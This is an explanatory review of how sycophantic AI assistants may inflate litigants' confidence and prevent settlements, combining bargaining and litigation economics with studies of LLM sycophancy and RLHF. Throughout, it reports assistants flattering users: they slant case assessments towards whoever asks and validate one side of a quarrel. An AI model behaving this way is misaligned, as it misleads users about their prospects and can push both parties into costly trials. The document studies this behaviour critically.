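# How sycophantic assistants distort users' beliefs in bargaining and dispute settlement

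## Sycophantic assistants, settlement and the question that joins them

People in legal disputes increasingly ask general-purpose AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini whether they will win, what their claim is worth and whether to accept a settlement offer. Researchers have found that these assistants tend to side with whoever is asking, which is known as sycophancy. Long before such assistants existed, economists and psychologists found that lawsuits often fail to settle when each side is too optimistic about the trial. A sycophantic assistant might therefore lead people to reject settlements that would have left both sides better off.

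In a hypothetical dispute, a builder fits a kitchen and the homeowner withholds the last $12,000 because the worktops have cracked. He blames her hot pans, she blames his fitting, and he sues. A neutral lawyer would give each side an even chance. The builder gives an assistant his account, the contract and photographs, and asks about his chances. The reply emphasizes the signed contract, the finished work and the owner's daily cooking in the kitchen, and calls his claim strong. The homeowner gives an assistant the same contract and photographs. Her reply emphasizes the cracks and a builder's duty to work with care, and calls her defence strong. Every point in both replies may be accurate. But the builder and the homeowner, who had both thought his chances were about even, now put them at 70% and 30% respectively, so at least one of them must be wrong.

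### What counts as sycophancy

Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to shift its answer towards what the user believes or wants, when that should not affect the answer. The builder's prospects depend on the contract and the cracks, not on who is asking. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) defines sycophancy more loosely, as seeking human approval in unwanted ways, but one of its tests fits the stricter definition well. The researchers asked five assistants, all long since superseded, to comment on arguments, poems and mathematical solutions. The comments were more positive when users said they had written the text or liked it, and more negative when users said they disliked it.

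An assistant can also be sycophantic without agreeing with any explicit claim. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, introduced the term social sycophancy for affirming the user's actions, perspective or self-image. Their example is a user who writes "I think I did something wrong". An assistant that replies that the user did what was right for them contradicts the user's stated belief but still tells the user what they hoped to hear. This form is easy to miss in a dispute, because it can make a party more certain of being in the right even if the assistant never predicts what a court would decide.

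An assistant is sometimes right to agree with a user. If the homeowner had cracked the worktops with a hammer, the builder's claim would be strong and an assistant ought to tell him so. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts only "inappropriate agreement" as sycophancy, meaning validation where the context calls for correction, qualification or resistance. Applying this definition requires judging the merits of what the user wrote, which is hard before a court has ruled. The kitchen case shows how to detect a problem without that judgment. If an assistant given the same facts puts the builder's chance of winning at 70% when he asks and the homeowner's at 70% when she asks, at least one estimate is wrong, whatever the true odds are.

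Plain error is a different problem from sycophancy. An assistant that misstates the deadline for suing will misstate it to both parties, so their estimates will move in the same direction and stay about as far apart as before. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) makes the same distinction, excluding mistakes that a model makes even when the user has signalled no view. Fabricated citations, in which an assistant invents a court decision, are errors of this sort and have had far more publicity. Courts sanctioned many lawyers over AI-written documents containing false information, a practice that has since died down, according to Axios' *AI legal advice is driving lawyers bananas*. An opponent or a judge can look up an invented case, but the concern here is a one-sided selection of real cases, which is much harder to catch.

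### How training on approval can produce it

Developers commonly finish training an assistant with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers and pick the one they prefer, and a second model, called the reward model, learns to predict their choices. Training then pushes the assistant towards answers that the reward model scores highly. If the people comparing answers even slightly prefer ones that agree with them, the reward model can learn that preference.

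Shapira and colleagues worked out when training turns that taste into behaviour. Suppose a user states a false belief and the untrained model agrees with it with probability p. For light training of strength β, the change is approximately

change in agreement ≈ β × p(1 − p) × (average reward for agreeing − average reward for correcting)

The bracket determines the direction of the change. Training makes agreement more common if agreeing answers score higher on average, and rarer if correcting answers do. The middle term determines how large the change can be. It is close to zero when the model is already sure of its answer and largest when p is one half. The theorem concerns false beliefs, not forecasts of litigation, but by the same arithmetic a biased reward would shift the model's answers most when a dispute is evenly balanced. When Shapira and colleagues scored agreeing and correcting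 answers with public reward models, agreement earned more on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts and correction earned more on the rest.

Researchers disagree about how strongly people prefer agreeable answers. Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 comparisons and found that matching the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred, though people also favoured truthful answers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues looked at three datasets and found a weaker preference for agreement than is usually claimed. For each dataset, they subtracted the share of comparisons in which people preferred the less agreeable answer from the share in which they preferred the more agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in one dataset, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third, and it was often largest where agreement was warranted.

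One of Shapira and colleagues' subsets, invalid moral or interpersonal claims, comes close to a quarrel, though. The difference there was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers to their own prompts, but −2.3 points in Community Alignment, a dataset built to sample diverse values across five countries. The researchers conjecture that the bias is worst when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer. The contrast is consistent with that, although the two datasets differ in many other ways.

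Something similar happened in public in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, made it noticeably more sycophantic, to the point of validating users' doubts and fuelling their anger, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The results of tests before launch had looked good, partly because the users who tried the new version liked it. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days of launching it.

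Models can become more sycophantic even without training on human approval. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, trained five models on warmer rewrites of ordinary answers, with no human ratings. The warm versions made more factual errors than the originals, and the difference grew to 11 percentage points when the user stated a false belief. Context in the prompt can also increase sycophancy. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that a one-paragraph profile of the user, placed just before the question, raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points on average, with almost no effect on one model and 21 points on another. Someone who has spent a week telling an assistant about a bad landlord has given it something like a profile, though the experiment used synthetic users.

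### Settlement, impasse and self-serving bias

A settlement is an agreement by which the parties end a dispute themselves, usually with the defendant paying the plaintiff to drop the claim. Trials are rare. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) estimated that around 5% of disputes entering the US courts end in trial, and suggested that the share might already be falling. It also reported that the vast majority of tort claims, which are claims for injury and similar wrongs, settle before trial.

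This is mostly because a trial decides who keeps the $12,000 without adding to it, and both sides pay to get there. If the builder and the homeowner each spend $2,000 on the hearing, and the loser does not reimburse the winner, going to court leaves them $4,000 poorer between them, whoever wins.

Each party compares a settlement offer with what they expect from trial. At even odds, the builder expects to win $6,000 on average and spend $2,000 on costs, so he should take anything above $4,000. The homeowner expects to lose $6,000 and spend $2,000, so she should pay anything up to $8,000. The sums in between are the settlement range. (Real litigants also care about risk, delay, precedent and vindication, which shift these limits.) After their evening with the assistant, the builder puts his chances at 70% and wants at least $6,400, while the homeowner puts them at 30% and will pay at most $5,600.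 No sum satisfies both. Each would now turn down a $6,000 settlement, even though at the true odds it is $2,000 better than trial for each of them.

The result is an impasse, in which the parties fail to agree before someone else decides the dispute or bargaining time runs out. Thompson and Loewenstein (1992), in *Egocentric interpretations of fairness*, considered impasses surprising because there is often a wide range of agreements that would benefit both sides and ample chance to talk. They attributed impasses to the complexity and ambiguity of conflicts, which let each side reach its own view of what is fair.

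Psychologists call this self-serving bias, the tendency to read the same evidence in a way that favours one's own side. In a study by Hastorf and Cantril, which Babcock and colleagues retell, Princeton and Dartmouth students watched a rough football game between their universities and counted the fouls. Students from each university counted more fouls by the other team than that team's own supporters did. In a lawsuit the bias appears as an expectation gap, which is the plaintiff's estimate of the plaintiff's chance of winning minus the defendant's estimate of that chance. For the builder and the homeowner, the gap grew from zero to 40 percentage points.

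Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, reviewed experiments in which self-serving bias caused impasse without any adviser, and they traced the bias to selective evaluation of information. Sycophancy is worrying in this setting because an assistant that lays out the user's best points and passes over the rest does the selecting for them, probably more fluently than they would have alone. The builder and the homeowner were unusual in starting from even odds, because most litigants will bring some bias with them. The assistant's effect is whatever it adds to or takes away from that bias.

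### How many people ask

About half of US adults now use AI chatbots, up from a third in 2024 (Pew Research Center, *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots*, 2026). In the same February 2026 survey of 5,119 adults, one in ten reported using them for emotional support (Pew Research Center, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026).

The closest figure for disputes comes from a British survey of 3,287 people, which the legal charity JUSTICE and the Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, ran between December 2025 and January 2026. JUSTICE's *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs* reports that 1,428 of them had had a legal dispute in the previous two years, and that 233 of those, or 16.3%, had used a chatbot for help with it. Among 18-to-24-year-olds with a dispute, the share was 26%. The researchers recruited through an online panel, whose members may be more willing than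 most people to try a chatbot.

JUSTICE's *One in six people with a legal problem turning to AI* (2026) draws on conversations that 77 chatbot users shared. Many concerned faulty goods, tenancies and dismissals, and they include plain questions such as "What are my rights?" Some people wanted comfort as well as legal information, and one, with a possible medical negligence claim, asked whether the chatbot agreed with their assessment. Only 6% of chatbot users had relied on the chatbot alone, but chatbot users as a group were less likely than other people with disputes to have consulted a solicitor (33.9% against 44.6%), who is the adviser best placed to tell a client that their case is weak.

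Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) provides one developer's figures on personal conflicts. In a sample of a million conversations from March and April 2026, about 6% sought personal guidance, and 12% of those were about relationships. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of the guidance conversations but in 25% of those about relationships, where Claude often agreed that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only one side. The rate rose from 9% to 18% when users pushed back. Legal questions were one of the nine categories, and Anthropic did not list them among the exceptions to the low overall rate. That counts somewhat against the worry, at least for users who ask a dry legal question rather than tell a story of betrayal.

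### The chain from answer to impasse

An assistant prevents the builder and the homeowner from settling only if four things happen in turn: it slants its assessment towards the user, the user believes it, the expectation gap widens, and the settlement range closes. If any of these steps fails, the two can still settle, so strong evidence for one step doesn't make up for weak evidence for another.

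Researchers can test for the slant without involving users by giving a model the same case file twice, once posing as the plaintiff and once as the defendant, and comparing its estimates. General sycophancy rates are only indirect evidence because they measure how often replies are agreeable, whereas a settlement depends on a probability or a sum of money.

Whether users believe a sycophantic assistant is harder to establish. A homeowner who knows that the assistant flatters everyone could discount its answer, and economic models of advice describe when such discounting undoes the slant. Experiments can test whether users do this, and there is some evidence that they may not. In the version of Cheng's study that appeared in *Science*, participants rated sycophantic and non-sycophantic assistants as equally objective, according to Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal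 advice*. However, those participants were discussing personal conflicts, and researchers asked them whether they felt in the right. That differs from expecting to win, since a builder can feel entirely in the right and still expect to lose because he never got the order in writing.

Whether the gap widens depends on what would have happened without the assistant. If the assistant only repeats the builder's existing optimism, he may become more confident in his estimate without changing it. If it replaces a loyal brother-in-law who would have promised him certain victory, the gap may even shrink. The baseline comes from bargaining experiments and field studies of negotiators, lawyers and litigants, which measure how far apart the two sides drift without AI.

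The parties can still settle with a wider gap, as long as the gap multiplied by the sum at stake is smaller than their combined trial costs. In the kitchen case, that allows a gap of up to 33 points. If the assistant had moved each of them by 10 points instead of 20, the range would have narrowed to between $5,200 and $6,800, and they could still have settled. This threshold comes from economic theory, and researchers use bargaining experiments and data on real cases to test whether people behave as the theory predicts.

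Court records, users' posts and lawyers' reports provide loose evidence about the whole chain at once. Dave Jochnowitz, a partner at a US law firm, told Axios that ChatGPT is telling clients "You got a killer case". Such testimony, like the filings in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*, an insurer's suit against the maker of ChatGPT, can show that the problem arises in practice, but not how often, or whether the same client would have settled after using a search engine instead. There is little systematic evidence on the people affected. The review in the Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026) found no study of how individuals were affected when an AI-assisted process triaged, advised on or decided their matter in a UK justice setting.

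## Economic theory: how much optimism stops a settlement

How optimistic the parties can be and still settle depends on the sum at stake and the cost of a trial. William Landes, John Gould and Richard Posner worked out the relation in separate articles in the early 1970s. *Suit, Settlement, and Trial* (Shavell, 1982) extended the analysis to the decision to sue and to different rules about who pays the legal costs. Under this approach, called the theory of divergent expectations, cases go to trial when the parties' forecasts of the outcome differ too much.

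### The settlement condition

Let J be the sum the court will award if the plaintiff wins, cP and cD the plaintiff's and the defendant's costs of going to trial, and pP and pD their estimates of the chance that the plaintiff wins. Assume for now that both are risk-neutral, which means that they care only about the average sum they expect to gain or lose. The plaintiff expects a trial to bring in pP × J − cP and will accept nothing less. The defendant expects it to cost pD × J + cD and will pay nothing more. Some sum suits both only if the plaintiff's minimum is no higher than the defendant's maximum, which is the same as

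(pP − pD) × J ≤ cP + cD

Dividing by J gives the largest gap they can tolerate, (cP + cD)/J, which in the kitchen dispute was 33 points.

Suppose a cyclist sues the owner of a delivery firm for $100,000 after a collision, and a trial would cost each of them $15,000. She puts her chances of winning at 60%, and he puts them at 45%. She will accept $45,000 or more, and he will pay up to $60,000, so they can settle anywhere in that $15,000 range. Their estimates differ by 15 percentage points, and they could still settle if the difference were as large as 30.

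Now suppose an assistant persuades the cyclist that her chances are 70%. Her minimum rises to $55,000, and the settlement range narrows to $5,000. If another assistant persuades the owner that the cyclist's chances are only 35%, his maximum falls to $50,000 and no settlement range remains. Moderate exaggerations of ten points can therefore prevent a settlement, even if neither party is certain of winning.

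Overestimating damages can also prevent a settlement. If the parties disagree about the award as well, each multiplies their own probability by their own estimate of the award, and the condition for settlement becomes pP × JP − pD × JD ≤ cP + cD. With her original 60% estimate, the cyclist can estimate the award at up to $125,000 before her minimum exceeds the owner's maximum of $60,000. At 70%, the limit is about $107,000. So an assistant that slightly overstates both the odds and the award can prevent a settlement that would still have been possible with either error alone.

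Low trial costs make settlement harder to reach, because settling saves less money. If the cyclist represents herself and spends $2,000 instead of $15,000, the largest gap between the two sides' forecasts that still allows a settlement falls from 30 percentage points to 17. The true figure is probably higher, because settling also spares her time and worry. An assistant that drafts her documents for free could therefore make impasse more likely even if its forecasts were neutral. Only the extra cost of going to trial matters here. Klerman and Lee, in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, point out that a plaintiff whose lawyer takes a third of the money either way saves nothing on fees by settling. If the cyclist had such an arrangement and put her chance of winning at 60%, she would hold out for $60,000, although her lawyer, who bears the cost of the trial, might press her to take less.

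The condition predicts impasse more reliably than it predicts settlement. If no sum suits both parties, they will certainly not settle, but Klerman and Lee note that it is much less obvious that they always settle when such a sum exists. They still have to find it, and each wants the larger share. Taken literally, the model implies that the cyclist's ten points do no harm on their own, because a $5,000 range remains. Economists disagree about whether a narrower range makes agreement harder. Dickinson, in *The Effects of Beliefs versus Risk Preferences on Bargaining Outcomes*, mentions the opposite view, that a wide range gives people more to fight over, but reads most of the laboratory evidence as favouring the view that narrow ranges make agreement harder.

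### Risk aversion

Most people would pay something to avoid a gamble for $100,000. If the cyclist and the owner would each give up $5,000 to avoid the uncertainty of a trial, her minimum falls and his maximum rises by that amount, which adds $10,000 to the right side of the condition. Even after both assistants have made their users more optimistic, the cyclist would then accept $50,000 and the owner would pay $55,000, so they could settle.

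Risk aversion lowers the smallest settlement a bargainer will accept, while optimism raises it, and a little optimism is enough to cancel a moderate dislike of risk. In Dickinson's example, a bargainer faces an even chance of $100 or $200 and values money by its square root. That person would accept as little as $146 or so for certain, although the gamble is worth $150 on average. Believing that the chance of the higher sum is 54% instead of 50% raises the minimum to about $150. In Dickinson's experiment, optimistic bargainers were significantly more likely to end in dispute, while risk preferences had no statistically significant effect on the dispute rate.

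In the formula that Dickinson takes from earlier work by Farber and Katz, the discount for risk also grows with the bargainer's uncertainty about the outcome, measured as variance. An assistant that makes users more certain of the result, as well as more hopeful, would therefore remove some of the caution that might have led them to settle.

But not everyone in a lawsuit dislikes risk. Hylton (2023) suggests that mutual optimism in litigation has a basis in prospect theory, a psychological account of risky choices in which people often gamble to avoid a sure loss. A defendant who sees any payment as a sure loss may be more willing to gamble than in the standard model.

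### When the loser pays

So far each side has paid its own costs, which is the usual rule in the United States. Under the English rule the loser pays both sides' costs, here C = cP + cD. The plaintiff now expects pP × J − (1 − pP) × C from a trial, because she pays everything if she loses and nothing if she wins. The defendant expects to pay pD × (J + C). Setting the plaintiff's figure at or below the defendant's and collecting terms gives

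pP − pD ≤ C/(J + C)

For the cyclist and the owner, that is 30,000/130,000, or about 0.23 instead of 0.30. The rule raises the difference between winning and losing from $100,000 to $130,000, so each point of disagreement is worth more money, but the joint saving from settling stays at $30,000.

| Cyclist's estimate | Owner's estimate | Range if each pays own costs | Range if the loser pays |
|---|---|---|---|
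| 60% | 45% | $45,000 to $60,000 | $48,000 to $58,500 |
| 70% | 45% | $55,000 to $60,000 | None |
| 70% | 35% | None | None |

Under this rule, ten points of added optimism on one side are enough to prevent a settlement. The cyclist, who now sees a 70% chance of winning, wants at least $61,000, and the owner, whose view has not changed, will pay no more than $58,500. Two parties who are both certain of winning cannot settle under the English rule, however expensive the trial, because each expects the other to pay for it.

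### The decision to sue

An assistant can also affect whether a plaintiff sues at all. If each side pays its own costs, a plaintiff who intends to go to trial if necessary should sue only if pP × J exceeds cP, which for the cyclist means a chance of winning above 15%. Suppose her true chance is 10%. Her claim is worth $10,000 on average and costs $15,000 to try, so she would drop it if she were well informed. If an assistant raises her estimate by ten points, to 20%, she expects to gain $5,000 after costs, and sues.

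If the owner knows that her true chance of winning is 10%, he still expects a trial to cost him $25,000, including his own costs. She will accept anything above $5,000, so they may well settle at $15,000. If she had been realistic, she would have got nothing. Bar-Gill (2002), in *The Success and Survival of Cautious Optimism*, notes both this advantage of optimism and the drawback that the plaintiff loses money on average if the case reaches trial.

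A study that looked only at filed cases would count this one as a success because it settled. But without the assistant, the cyclist would not have sued and the owner would have kept his $15,000. Counting settlements can hide some of the effects of a slant. In this example, the English rule raises the chance of winning that a plaintiff needs before suing from 15% to 23%. The cyclist, who believes she has a 20% chance, would then not sue, although a more confident plaintiff would be harder to settle with.

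### Random errors, slanted errors and the cases that reach trial

Parties can disagree without any bias. George Priest and Benjamin Klein published the best-known model of such disagreement in 1984, and Klerman and Lee explain how it works. The model places each dispute on a line according to how far the defendant's conduct departed from the legal standard. In a collision, the less care the driver took, the further to the right the case lies. The plaintiff wins every case to the right of the standard and loses every case to the left of it. Neither party knows exactly where their case lies, so each estimates its position with a random error.

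If one party places the case exactly on the standard and the other places it one standard deviation to the left, they estimate the plaintiff's chance of winning at 50% and 16%. That 34-point gap is enough to keep the cyclist and the owner from settling. But if they place the case two and three standard deviations to the left, their estimates are about 2% and 0.1%. They disagree about the facts by the same amount, but the disagreement hardly affects what either would settle for. Close cases are therefore the most likely to go to trial. Priest and Klein concluded that plaintiffs' share of victories at trial approaches one half as predictions become more accurate, if both sides have the same amount at stake.

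Landeo (2014), in *Law and Economics and Tort Litigation Institutions*, stresses that these errors are independent and average out to zero. A plaintiff is as likely to be too pessimistic as too optimistic, and many errors help the parties settle. A sycophantic assistant would instead push plaintiffs' estimates up and defendants' estimates down. Suppose, more simply than in Priest and Klein's model, that the gap between the two parties' estimates varies from case to case along a normal curve, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 15 points. If the parties can settle despite a gap of up to 30 points, about 2% of cases exceed the limit. Adding ten points of optimism on one side raises that to 9%, and adding ten on both sides raises it to 25%. These figures are only illustrative, but they show how a bias too small to prevent settlement in a typical case could still multiply the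 number of trials.

Most of the harm would probably be in close cases. If an assistant shifts a user's view of the facts by half a standard deviation, a party who would have put their chance of winning at 50% puts it at 69%, while one who would have put it at 2% puts it at 7%. The arithmetic of Shapira and colleagues similarly implies that a biased reward changes a model's answer most when the model is about equally likely to give either answer.

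Since settlement depends on the parties' beliefs and on the facts, the cases that reach trial are not a random sample of disputes. Klerman and Lee describe a study by David Studdert and Michelle Mello in which experts reviewed the files of medical malpractice claims, both settled and tried. Only 10% of the claims that involved a medical error went to trial, compared with 23% of those that did not. Klerman and Lee, with Eric Helland, found little or no selection by value in a set of New York City cases, but most of the research shows some selection. A researcher who reads only judgments therefore sees only disputes in which settlement failed, and can't tell how often assistants mislead people or how they affect the average user.

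Even a large effect could be hard to see in trial results. If assistants flattered plaintiffs and defendants equally, more cases would go to trial, but in a model like Priest and Klein's those cases would still cluster around the legal standard, and plaintiffs would still win about half of them. If only plaintiffs used such assistants, weaker cases would reach trial and plaintiffs would win less often. The number of trials is also an imperfect measure. Trials are rare in the United States, but Klerman and Lee put the settlement rate there at only about two-thirds, because judges decide many cases on motions. Outside the United States, the settlement rate is often 20% or less.

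### Private information, the main rival

Many economists now explain failed settlements without assuming that either party has mistaken beliefs. In *Litigation and Settlement under Imperfect Information* (Bebchuk, 1984), the defendant knows how likely the court is to find him liable, while the plaintiff knows only how that probability varies among defendants like him. She makes a single demand, and if he rejects it, they go to trial.

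A version with only two kinds of defendant shows how this produces trials. Suppose that half of the drivers whom cyclists sue were careless and would lose 70% of the time, and the other half were more careful and would lose 30% of the time. The stakes and costs are as before. A careless driver will pay up to $85,000 to avoid a trial, and a careful one up to $45,000. If the cyclist demands $45,000, every driver accepts. If she demands $85,000, the careless drivers pay it and the careful ones go to trial, where she expects to net $15,000 after costs. She then averages $50,000, so the higher demand is better for her even though half the cases end in court.

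Nobody in this example is biased. The cyclist's estimate of 50% is correct on average, and each driver's estimate is correct too. When she meets a careful driver, their estimates differ by 20 points, well below the 30 at which a settlement is still possible. Given their current beliefs, both would prefer a range of settlements to a trial, but she demands more than a careful driver would pay, in the hope that this one is careless.

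The optimism and private-information explanations share some predictions. According to Landeo, Bebchuk's model also produces more trials when the stakes rise or legal costs fall, so neither pattern can show which explanation is right. The explanations differ in their predictions about who wins. Daughety and Reinganum (2014) explain in *Settlement and Trial* that when defendants know more than plaintiffs, those with a bad case accept the demand and those with a good case refuse it. Trials therefore favour defendants, with no tendency towards an even split. That fits Studdert and Mello's evidence on doctors, who presumably know more than their patients about what went wrong. The evidence isn't decisive, because doctors also have a reputation to protect, and Priest and Klein's model predicts fewer victories for plaintiffs when defendants have more to lose.

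The parties' forecasts offer a better test. If private information is the only problem, people who give themselves a 60% chance should win about 60% of the time, and across all cases the two sides' estimates of their own success should add up to 100% on average. Under mutual optimism, the estimates add up to more than 100%. The two explanations also suggest different remedies. Daughety and Reinganum describe a model by Joel Sobel in which making the defendant disclose what he knows always reduces the chance of a trial. Disclosure would help the builder and the homeowner in the kitchen dispute much less, because they gave their assistants the same contract and photographs and came away with opposite views.

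Real disputes can involve both problems. *Playing against an Apparent Opponent* (Landeo, Nikitin and Izmalkov, 2012) studies a plaintiff who privately knows her financial losses and a defendant who does not, when both hold self-serving beliefs about what the court will award for pain and suffering. Neither is aware of any bias, and each assumes that the other holds the same beliefs. Bias on either side makes a trial more likely. Assuming shared beliefs can also keep a party from learning from a refusal. A cyclist who trusts her assistant's forecast has less reason to reconsider when the owner refuses, and may decide that he is bluffing. If she knew that the forecast might be inflated, she could take his refusal as a sign that her case was weaker than she thought.

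### Waiting for evidence

Parties usually have more than one chance to settle, so optimism that is too weak to prevent a settlement can still delay it. *Waiting to Persuade* (Yildiz, 2004) showed that optimism about one's bargaining power can cause long delays if the parties expect to learn more as they negotiate, because each waits for events to prove the other wrong. Without that expectation, such optimism does not cause delay.

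Vasserman and Yildiz (2018), in *Pretrial Negotiations Under Optimism*, applied this idea to lawsuits. In their basic model a decisive piece of evidence may turn up at any time before the trial, and the parties settle as soon as it does. The plaintiff thinks it will probably help her, and the defendant thinks it will probably help him. Waiting one more period seems worthwhile to the pair if

expectation gap × chance that the evidence arrives × settlement if it shows liability > joint cost of waiting

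Suppose the cyclist and the owner are waiting for footage from a security camera that may or may not have recorded the collision. There is a 10% chance each month that someone finds it, and keeping the case open costs them a combined $1,000 a month. If they have equal bargaining power and equal costs, they would settle for the full $100,000 if the footage showed that he was liable, and for nothing if it showed he wasn't. With a gap of 5 points, waiting a month seems to be worth $500, which is less than it costs, so they settle at once. With their original gap of 15 points, it seems to be worth $1,500, so they wait. If nobody finds the footage, they settle just before the trial, because 15 points is less than the 30 that would send them to court. With a gap of 35 points, they would go to trial.

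In this example, a slant causes delay once it pushes the gap past 10 points, a third of the gap needed to cause an impasse. If the trial is a year away and no evidence appears, the parties spend $12,000 to reach an agreement they could have had at the start. A study that measured only whether the parties eventually settled would miss that cost.

Late settlements are common, as the model predicts. Vasserman and Yildiz cite a study of civil cases in Arizona in which 70% settled within 30 days of the trial date and 13% on the date itself. Other theories can also explain this pattern, so it is weak evidence that optimism causes late settlement. Under the English rule, legal costs add to what each side expects to win, which makes trials more likely and, in their model, makes waiting more attractive.

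### When optimism pays

Optimism has survived among lawyers even though they see the results of many cases. Bar-Gill explains this by arguing that moderate optimism is profitable. A party who sincerely expects to do well at trial will refuse a low offer, and an opponent who wants to avoid the cost of a trial has to offer more. Bargaining theorists call such optimism a commitment device, because the optimist can't be talked into backing down.

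Suppose that the cyclist's true chance of winning is 50% and that both parties know it. She will accept $35,000 and the owner will pay $65,000. If they split the difference, as Bar-Gill assumes, they settle at $50,000. If she alone becomes ten points more optimistic, her minimum rises to $45,000 and they settle at $55,000. If she becomes thirty points more optimistic, they settle at $65,000, the most he will pay, and she has gained $15,000. With one more point of optimism, they go to trial, where she can expect only $35,000 after costs, so she loses twice what she had gained.

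Bar-Gill imagined a large population of litigants or lawyers with different levels of optimism, where the more successful levels spread through imitation and competition. Pessimists die out because they settle for too little, and extreme optimists die out because they go to trial too often. If everyone ends up equally optimistic, the only stable level is half the largest gap that still allows a settlement, which is 15 points for each side in the cyclist's case. At that level, she and the owner can settle only at exactly $50,000. Anyone less optimistic would get worse terms, and anyone more optimistic would never settle.

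This leaves no room for ordinary uncertainty. In one of Bar-Gill's numerical examples, the stakes are $500, total costs are $100, and the defendant also makes a small random error about the odds. Realistic parties would always settle, because the settlement range is wide enough to absorb the error. Optimistic parties, with the roughly 7 points each that competition selects, settle only 86% of the time. Under the English rule, competition selects slightly less optimism and 82% settle. Only 68% would have settled under that rule if optimism had stayed at 7 points.

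That last figure may be the most relevant to assistants. Lawyers who are too optimistic for the local rules lose money and clients, and may adjust or leave the profession. Training on users' approval does not tie an assistant's slant to a particular court's cost rules, and users usually approve of an answer long before they learn how the case turned out. Most users will also have few lawsuits to learn from. Any benefit to them would therefore be partly luck, since the slant would have to be large enough to improve their terms but small enough to leave a range of settlements both sides would accept.

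Users who underestimate their case could reliably gain from a more optimistic assistant. A tenant who wrongly thinks she has no case may accept almost nothing, and an assistant that raises her estimate towards the truth gets her a better settlement with little risk of impasse. Other users benefit only if the opponent gives way. In Landeo and colleagues' model, bias also commits the parties to tough positions, but it leaves the informed plaintiff worse off.

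Bar-Gill's model predicts that parties who can choose their sources of information will prefer those that give flattering estimates. Lawyers might raise a client's expected return by overstating the odds, although this would breach their professional ethics, and Bar-Gill thought that a society that values settlement has good reason to enforce those ethics. Each party's own interest conflicts with their shared interest in settling. The cyclist and the owner would each like to be the only one with a flattering assistant. If both have one, and each becomes ten percentage points more optimistic, they will still split the difference at $50,000, but the range of settlements both would accept will be $10,000 wide instead of $30,000, so a smaller further disagreement could prevent a settlement.

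## Models of advice: when a slanted adviser changes a user's beliefs

A slanted answer need not move the user's estimate, although the examples so far have assumed that it does. A cyclist who knows that her assistant makes every claim sound ten points stronger than it is can subtract ten points and reach the same estimate as she would with a neutral adviser. The slant distorts her beliefs only if she misjudges what the assistant has left out.

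### Naive and discounting users

Suppose the cyclist and the owner of the delivery firm both start by giving her even odds of winning, and five facts favour each side. For instance, the driver was on the phone, but the cyclist had no lights. Each fact has a likelihood ratio of 1.3, which means that a fact in her favour is 1.3 times as common in cases that plaintiffs win as in cases they lose. If the facts are independent, each one in her favour multiplies her odds by 1.3 and each one against her divides them by 1.3. Someone who weighed all ten would stay at 50%.

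Her assistant mentions each favourable consideration with probability 0.8 and each unfavourable one with probability 0.5, so on average she hears 4 points for her and 2.5 against. If she is naive, and takes the reply as a fair summary, her odds become

1.3^(4 − 2.5) ≈ 1.48

or a probability of about 60%. An assistant with the same habit, advising the owner, leads him to put her chances at about 40%. That 20-point gap would still let them settle. But if they had started from 60% and 45%, as in the earlier example, the same two replies would have taken them to about 69% and 36%, which is too far apart.

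A discounting user, by contrast, knows that the assistant leaves out half of the bad points and a fifth of the good ones, so she divides the number of bad points she hears by 0.5 and the number of good points by 0.8. If she hears four good points and two or three bad ones, she infers about five of each, so on average her estimate stays near 50%. A single reply can still mislead her. If it contains four good points and only one bad one, she infers five and two, and her estimate rises to 69%. But such errors are random, like those in Priest and Klein's model.

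The assumed slant is about the right size. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) found that an ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise a consideration when that consideration supported the user's initial leaning, although they argue that users allow for the usual amount of slant.

The discount also has to be the right size. If the cyclist applied the same discount to an honest assistant that mentions 80% of the points on each side, she would hear four of each, infer five good points and eight bad ones, and put her chances at 31%. She might then settle for far too little.

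People can fail to discount an argument even when they know they have heard only one side. Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996), in *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, gave 137 students summaries of six legal disputes and asked them to predict how many of 20 jurors, who had read both sides' arguments, would favour the plaintiff. Students who read only one side were repeatedly told that the jurors had seen more, but they still predicted an average of 12.3 votes after reading the plaintiff's arguments and 9.5 after reading the defendant's. They were also more confident than students who had read both sides, though generally less accurate. When actors delivered longer arguments on video, the difference grew to nearly 5 votes, and it was largest when the jurors were evenly split.

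Everyone read a background summary that contained all the facts in the arguments, so the students could have worked out most of the missing side themselves. The students also had no stake in the disputes. A litigant who wants to believe an assistant's answer would presumably discount it less than they did, although the answer, unlike a plaintiff's brief, usually includes some of the points against the user.

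### Sycophancy as biased sampling

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, also treat sycophancy as a bias in the evidence that users see. In their model, a user has some initial evidence, d₀, and believes each hypothesis h with probability p(h | d₀). She picks a hypothesis, h*, at random according to those probabilities and tells the chatbot. An impartial chatbot ignores h* and gives her an example drawn from the real world. With enough of these, she comes to favour the hypothesis closest to the truth. A sycophantic chatbot instead draws its example, d₁, from the world as it would be if h* were true. The user takes the example as impartial and updates by Bayes' rule. Averaged over everything she might have said and been shown,

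average of p(h | d₀, d₁) = p(h | d₀)

so her belief does not move. The examples arrive with exactly the frequencies she already expected, and on average they teach her nothing.

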